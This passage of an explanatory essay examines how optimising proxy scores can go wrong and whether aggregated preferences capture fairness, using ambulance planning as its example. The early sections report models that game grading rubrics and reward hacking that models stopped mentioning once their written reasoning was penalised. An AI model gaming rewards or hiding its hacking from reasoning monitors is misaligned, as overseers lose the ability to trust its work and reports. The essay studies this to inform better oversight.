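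Adding up the criteria can itself reward worse answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers had edited the untrained model's answers to see what the rubrics rewarded. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

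*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a comparable failure in law. A model's training score rose while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

This doesn't always happen. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same kind of training to creative writing, quality on the separate criteria rose by 16 points, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. A health service also has far fewer policies to choose from than a language model has possible answers, so its losses may be smaller.

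Learning the score from more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested scores learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a separate score as the standard of real quality. The largest gain in real quality from optimising a learned score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that trend continued, a further improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

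### When a warning sign disappears

Planners who notice that their score leaves something out may add a visible sign of it, but optimising the score can make that sign unreliable. *Reward hacking* means raising a score through shortcuts that defeat its purpose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning.

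*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

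Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A health service could make the same mistake if it measured crews' exhaustion by their complaints, because managers could then improve the score by discouraging complaints.

### Remedies and their costs

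Planners can penalise uncertainty by subtracting each policy's margin of error from its score. A search program that is still learning may instead add the margin, which led it to try policy D in the earlier example. Subtracting the margin gives B 0.53, D 0.35 and F −0.05, so the service would adopt B, even though D might be better. If all the margins are equal, subtracting them doesn't change which policy scores highest.

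One way to estimate the margin is to train several scores and measure how much they disagree, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. But if none of the scores includes exhaustion, they will all agree on policy G. Minimax regret has the same limitation, since it protects against a wrong weight but not a missing metric.

Planners can also stay close to options they already know, for example by allowing only a few ambulance stations to move. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine could keep every attribute outside the proxy at its present value, a suitable proxy would rise only when true utility rose. Nobody can enforce this for attributes they haven't thought of, but small changes will usually have smaller side effects. Staying close also rules out large improvements, so a village that has always waited too long for an ambulance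 will probably continue to. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored the quality of medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop nearly all learning.

A fixed limit on working hours would rule out policy G whatever its score. But the search may then select policies that work crews right up to the limit, so planners must set it at a level that would be acceptable every week. The limit would also reject a policy that exceeds it slightly but saves many more lives.

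*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested something similar by grouping the medical criteria. A group earned points only if an answer met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the doctors' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, mostly because of the grouping. It remained well below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because points were still summed across groups, so the model could gain by adding material.

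Stopping early avoids the later decline, but the training score doesn't show developers when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weak judge, the training score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the score given by the leading models had peaked. They found a substitute that needs no outside judge. It measures how likely the model is to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it gives when shown the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the leading models' score. But it can't detect gaps in the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept improving until the end of training, even though the leading models preferred the untrained model's medical answers when they judged without the rubric.

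Yang and colleagues instead made late training less harmful by randomly ignoring 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded at every step. On science questions, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The best score at any point in training rose by only about two points, so the method mainly helps developers who would otherwise train for too long.

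The remaining option is to ask people again about the proposed winner. Planners should describe policy G in full, with its rosters, and ask ambulance crews among others. Someone may then notice the exhaustion that the metrics didn't measure. New answers also give a less biased estimate of the winner's quality, because the search didn't use them to choose it. People's answers to moral questions vary from day to day, so planners should ask more than once.

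Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give some theoretical support for repeated checks. They prove that a machine can keep improving outcomes if people regularly update the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. The proof requires that the machine waste no resources and act slowly enough for people to respond, and that people recognise these attributes. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates a related process for language models by revising the grading criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes research in which retraining a score on new human feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the one before.

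Asking again takes time, and it can introduce selection errors of its own. Suppose a panel wrongly approves 5% of bad policies, and its mistakes are independent. If planners keep proposing bad policies until it approves one, they have a 51% chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. They can reduce this risk by limiting the number of proposals in advance, or by trying the approved policy in one district first. A trial delays any benefit to the other districts, and exposes people in the chosen one to harms the panel missed.

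## Whether meeting preferences meets the ethical criterion

Even if the health service has learned every resident's preferences correctly and combined them by a rule that everyone accepts, the highest-scoring policy may be popular and still unfair. Sparrow notes that, as the history of slavery shows, most people can be wrong about what is ethical, and so can the law. In a society whose citizens accepted slavery, a policy based on an accurate survey of their preferences would have allowed it.

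### Wanting an option and judging it fair

A preference can be a wish or a judgment. Suppose 60 of 100 residents live in the town and 40 in the countryside. If planners ask which ambulance policy each resident *wants*, the townspeople choose A and the others choose C, so A wins 60 to 40. If planners ask which policy is *fairest*, 70 residents, some from each group, might choose B. These results don't contradict each other, but only the second question is about the ethical criterion, which here is fairness.

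*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) warns that researchers often confuse different kinds of preference. In one example, most users surveyed say they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. A developer could conclude that the model would please its users, but not that releasing it would be right, because the survey question left out the copyright holders' claims.

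The kidney surveys asked people to judge who *should* get the kidney. People may still say who they want to get it instead, and even a sincere judgment about fairness can be mistaken.

### Objections to counting every preference

People who are deprived of something may come to want it less. Preferences that shrink in this way to fit what a person can get are called *adaptive*. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed an example in 1983, the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water but did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme told them otherwise. Similarly, villagers who have always waited 40 minutes for an ambulance may give coverage little weight. A score learned from their answers would then help to justify leaving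 them to wait.

But people can also adjust their wishes for good reasons. A farmer who moved to a remote valley knowing that help was far away made a considered choice, and officials who discount the farmer's answer mistake that choice for unconscious adaptation. Elster distinguished such adaptation from deliberately changing one's own desires. Planners can look for the difference by describing a better service that is actually available and asking again. The women in Nussbaum's example began to demand better conditions once they knew about them.

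Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, about what someone gets for themselves, from *external* preferences, about what others get. He imagined healthy citizens who, out of racism, want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If planners count these preferences, the black patient may lose the medicine because of other people's contempt. External preferences that favour others also distort the total. If ten people want an ambulance station nearby and ten friends elsewhere support them, their wish counts twice as much as the same wish from ten people without such support.

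Excluding all external preferences would exclude most judgments about fairness, because they are usually about other people. A townsperson who thinks remote villages deserve better cover has an external preference, but it is the kind of answer the planners asked for. Dworkin's distinction therefore works better for wishes than for judgments. If the racists present their view as a judgment about who deserves the medicine, planners need some other reason to exclude it.

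Suppose 1,000 residents dislike a family and would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from seeing it lose its ambulance cover, while the family would lose 500 units. Adding up the scores favours removing the cover. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding scores, excluded hostile preferences such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to others rest on goodwill, so we can't have a duty to help one person hurt another.

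One reply is that hostile preferences are too uncommon to decide many cases. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, considers this inadequate. It would make the family's cover depend on how many people dislike them. A better reply is that planners can ask people what they think is fair, since few would openly say that their spite makes a policy fair. Someone can still disguise spite as a complaint about cost.

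**Ignorance.** A resident may prefer policy A only because they falsely believe that patients in remote areas rarely survive the journey to hospital. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* cites a similar claim by Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1976 that Americans would find the death penalty unjust if they knew more about it. Ignorance is easier to correct than deprivation or hostility, because planners can supply the facts and ask again. But they still have to choose which facts to supply, and a page about children who died waiting will influence people differently from a page about costs.

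### Laundering, idealising and setting limits

Goodin proposes *laundering* preferences, which means screening them before adding them up. He calls this an input filter and contrasts it with an output filter, such as a right, which removes certain options whatever people want.

Ruling out policies that violate rights can give a different result from ignoring hostile preferences. Suppose three policies cost the same. Policy X gives an unpopular village no ambulance service, Y gets an ambulance there in 30 minutes, and Z gets one there in 15. The village's 40 inhabitants want the best service, and 60 people who live elsewhere want the village to have the worst. A right to some ambulance service rules out X, but the 60 can still outvote the villagers and choose Y over Z. If planners instead ignore the hostile preferences, Z wins.

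Laundering people's preferences doesn't have to mean overruling them. Goodin argues that a person's other preferences can be a reason to disregard one of them. For example, a smoker who has repeatedly tried to quit probably doesn't want officials to count each cigarette as a preference for smoking. Goodin also argues that people have to launder their own preferences to some extent when they make decisions together. A resident at a public meeting, for instance, has to give a reason that the villagers might accept.

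Harsanyi suggested using *true* preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes how researchers might estimate these for kidney allocation. They would give people different amounts of information and measure how their answers changed. They would also vary the number of facts about each patient, to see when people became confused, and leave out features such as race. A computer model could then predict what a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. would decide if rested, informed and unbiased. The surgeon would still make the decision, but would have a reason to reconsider it if the model's prediction differed from theirs.

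The paper acknowledges that it doesn't test all of these steps. Nobody can interview the fully informed surgeon to check the prediction. Hidden bias can also survive, because a patient's postcode may reveal race or wealth even when the model isn't given either directly.

Better information also doesn't settle every conflict within a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that someone's informed preferences can still change because their values change, and that the later preferences are then no more informed than the earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* adds that preferences exist at several levels, and that it is unclear which should have authority. For example, a resident might want to pay lower taxes this year, to have a good ambulance service in old age, and to be the sort of person who looks after neighbours.

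### Deciding which preferences to exclude

Each of these repairs requires an ethical decision. Suppose a farmer resents the town for having five ambulances when the village has none. Planners will exclude the resentment as envy if they think this distribution is fair, but call it a legitimate complaint if they think it is unfair. To classify the farmer's preference, they need a view about fairness, which is what they had hoped to learn from the survey.

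Harsanyi noticed part of this problem. He wanted to exclude all illegitimate interests, but remarked that the philosopher who had proposed this gave no clear formal criterion for identifying them. Rights raise a similar difficulty. Goodin considers the traditional idea that they should protect actions that concern only the person acting. Taken literally, this would protect no actions, because every action affects somebody else. John Stuart Mill avoided this by counting only effects on interests that people have a right to protect, but the definition then assumes the rights it was supposed to justify.

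At some point, somebody has to make an ethical judgment that doesn't rest on a survey, even if planners ask the residents which preferences to exclude. Some residents would answer that question out of prejudice too, so planners would have to decide which of those answers to exclude. Asking the residents again would raise the same problem.

This argument defeats the claim that preferences alone can determine what is fair, but it is less damaging to a planner who admits to starting with some ethical assumptions. Nobody needs a complete definition of fairness to know that racial contempt shouldn't decide who gets medicine. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* reports preliminary surveys in which the vast majority of people agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Respondents disagreed about violent crime and the number of dependents. Planners could exclude the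 features that nearly everyone rejects, but they would have to defend any decision about the disputed ones as their own.

Even widespread agreement doesn't prove that a preference is ethical, and the judgment of a small group deserves more caution. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) describes a Seattle committee that chose which patients would receive dialysis in the 1960s. Its members relied heavily on their ideas of a patient's worth to society, and these gave great weight to economic status. A program trained on their decisions would have learned to favour richer patients, and the more accurately it predicted those decisions, the more reliably it would have done so.

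### Three views of what the answers are

How planners should respond to such errors depends on how people's answers relate to fairness. Philosophers disagree about that relationship, and the method must pass a different test under each view.

| View | What people's answers are | What the method needs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Evidence about a moral fact | Reliable judges whose errors are not shared | The chosen policy is wrong, even if everyone approves of it |
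| Constructivist | The source of the standard, if people form them suitably | Defensible conditions for forming them | People would answer differently under those conditions |
| Proceduralist | Contributions to a joint decision | Fair rules that apply to everyone | Someone breaks, rigs or unfairly designs the rules |

### Answers as evidence

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes about them. If they are right, planners can treat residents as imperfect judges of what is right and hope that their errors cancel out. The best-known support for this hope is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as the first and simplest of a family of results about when larger groups judge better.

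Condorcet's theorem applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes must be *independent*, meaning that one person being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

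With three people, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.55, this is about 57.5%, slightly better than one person alone. Larger groups do much better, but if p is below one half, they do much worse:

| Number of people | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
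| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Planners can't tell from the votes which column applies to them. If about 55% of 1,001 residents say that policy B is fair, it could be fair and the residents slightly more likely to be right than wrong, or it could be unfair and the residents slightly more likely to be wrong. Engineers can check p for an ordinary measuring instrument on examples whose answers they know, but to check it for ethical judgements, planners would first have to agree on some answers.

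Independence is also hard to secure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misleading news story reaches everyone, and each resident has a 30% chance of being right if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Each resident's overall chance of being right is 57%, which is above one half, but the majority of even a huge group is right only about 90% of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong when the story appears.

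This illustrates the tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann identify in *Jury Theorems*. Once we take the story into account, the residents' votes are independent, but the residents are no longer competent in the cases where the story misleads them. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions. They think the more modest claim, that larger groups are more reliable, still holds.

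Some shared influences may come from evolution. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to question their reliability. If natural selection made people favour their own group because this helped them survive, asking a million more people would not remove the bias. A realist therefore has to look at people's reasons as well as count their votes. The theorem also does not support voting on wishes, because residents who report what they want for themselves are not all answering the same question.

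### What a moral benchmark measures

Realism also matters when researchers try to measure how ethical a machine is. A *benchmark* is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers, which requires correct answers to compare them with. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that researchers who build moral benchmarks therefore assume, usually without saying so, that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Both assumptions are controversial in *metaethics*, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are. Some philosophers think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and others think that all such claims are false.

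LaCroix and Luccioni use the Moral Machine data as an example. The data record what people said a driverless car should do, so a car that matches them agrees with public opinion but isn't necessarily ethical. They add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to expose conflicts between theories, not to have right answers. A manufacturer could still advertise a close match with the data as proof that its car is more ethical than a competitor's.

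LaCroix and Luccioni also consider the reply that a computer can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns don't exist, so perhaps it could learn morality without moral facts. They answer that pictures of unicorns do exist and supply the correct labels. Someone who rejects moral realism can still measure agreement with social conventions, but they think most researchers intend to measure something more.

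LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion that an ethics benchmark is impossible goes further than this argument. If constructivism is right, agreement with suitably formed judgments would measure ethics. But constructivism is also a disputed metaethical view, so their main complaint still applies. Researchers could avoid it by reporting that a system agreed with 90% of a named group's answers, without calling the system 90% ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly prefer to talk about "values", because the word prompts people to ask whose values they are.

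### Preferences that make a policy fair

For a constructivist, a policy is fair *because* people would accept it under suitable conditions, not because of a separate fact that residents might all miss. On this view, survey answers are closer to the criterion than they are for a realist, but planners have to say which conditions are suitable and show that people answered under them.

This leads back to the problem of exclusion. If the conditions include being fair-minded, they rely on the idea of fairness that they are meant to explain. If they include only knowing the facts and reasoning consistently, a well-informed, consistent racist might meet them. Fully informed people may also still disagree. A constructivist could then accept that some questions about fairness have no single answer, or add a rule for combining people's views, but that rule would need its own justification.

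In his version of *contractualism*, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon tries to avoid some of these difficulties by asking which principles nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) turns this test into a formal exchange of arguments. Objections must be personal (about what a principle does to a person), individual (each person's objection stands alone) and generic (anyone in a similar position could raise it).

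Suppose covering a remote valley would make each of 10,000 townspeople wait two minutes longer for non-urgent help. A planner who adds up the delays gets 20,000 minutes. Scanlon's test instead compares one townsperson's two minutes with the risk that someone in the valley will die. It also excludes spite, because "I dislike that family" is not an objection that anyone in a similar position could raise. But somebody still has to make an ethical judgment about when an objection is strong enough to make rejection reasonable.

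### Legitimacy through procedure

A procedure can justify a result. If two patients have equal medical claims to a kidney and a fair coin toss decides between them, the winner is entitled to the kidney because of the toss. If a doctor rigged the toss and the same patient won, the allocation would be identical but illegitimate.

A proceduralist likewise judges the ambulance policy by whether the residents had a fair say, under rules that the planners published before seeing any answers. Many choices that look technical then matter ethically, such as how to rescale scores or whether to take a mean or a median. A planner who tried both the mean and the median and kept the one that selected B would have undermined the decision, even if B was a good policy.

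Legitimacy is a more modest claim than fairness, since someone can accept that an election was legitimate and still think the voters chose badly. This makes proceduralism attractive when people disagree deeply, but a good procedure can still produce a cruel policy. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) notes that majority mechanisms tend to suppress minority voices, and that better procedures may not be enough to correct an imbalance of power. It draws on care ethics, which requires specific protection for people recognised as suffering or vulnerable. Planners who add such protections are judging the outcome as well as the procedure, so they need some view of what a fair outcome is.

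### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI system can aim to satisfy preferences if its task is narrow, such as planning a trip. They reject this as a general aim for AI, an approach they call *preferentist* and find in the usual methods of training language models. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not the most basic thing to aim for. A person's preferences can also be incomplete, change, or be ethically unacceptable, and the preferences themselves don't determine what to do in those cases. They conclude that designers of systems with a wider scope need a standard that doesn't consist of preferences.

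Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using the norms that suit a system's role. An AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, for example by helping its user with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and by refusing to harm others. The people affected should negotiate these norms. Preferences remain useful as information. When people compare a language model's answers, they argue, people are usually judging how well each answer meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

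This fits public services well, because we already expect a dispatcher to ignore a caller's race however residents feel about it. But the norms of a role may not settle a trade-off. Das lists three principles that institutions commonly use to allocate scarce resources. They can help whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will gain most. Suppose three patients need the only intensive-care bed, and a doctor rates their prospects from 0 to 1:

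| Patient | Without the bed | With the bed | Gain | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Greatest need |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Greatest gain |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Best final condition |

Das doesn't think any of these principles is best everywhere. Emergency triage usually favours the greatest gain, while organ allocation often favours the sickest, partly so that patients don't feel society could abandon them. A role can therefore narrow the choice, but planners designing an ambulance service would still have to decide how to weigh lives saved against coverage of remote areas.

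Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible for prohibitions and less so for trade-offs. Where people don't agree, they suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, or letting each group run its own system if that system has little effect on others. Towns and villages that share one fleet can't run separate systems, and hypothetical agreement raises the same difficulties as idealised preferences.

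Later work has mostly supported their diagnosis. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that the standard training method treats a deep moral commitment and a superficial liking the same way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) agrees that people's comparisons are judgments against a standard, and adds that the data don't update as norms change. Norms that people negotiated once and never revisited would have the same problem.

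Papers agree less on how far norms should prevail over preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, but someone must then decide when. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target, arguing that even coherent, locally accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard under which AI must be accurate rather than flattering and honest rather than validating. It denies that this standard is alien to people, because they aspire to it when they reflect on the AI they would want. That defence relies on idealised preferences, so someone has to judge which aspirations should count.
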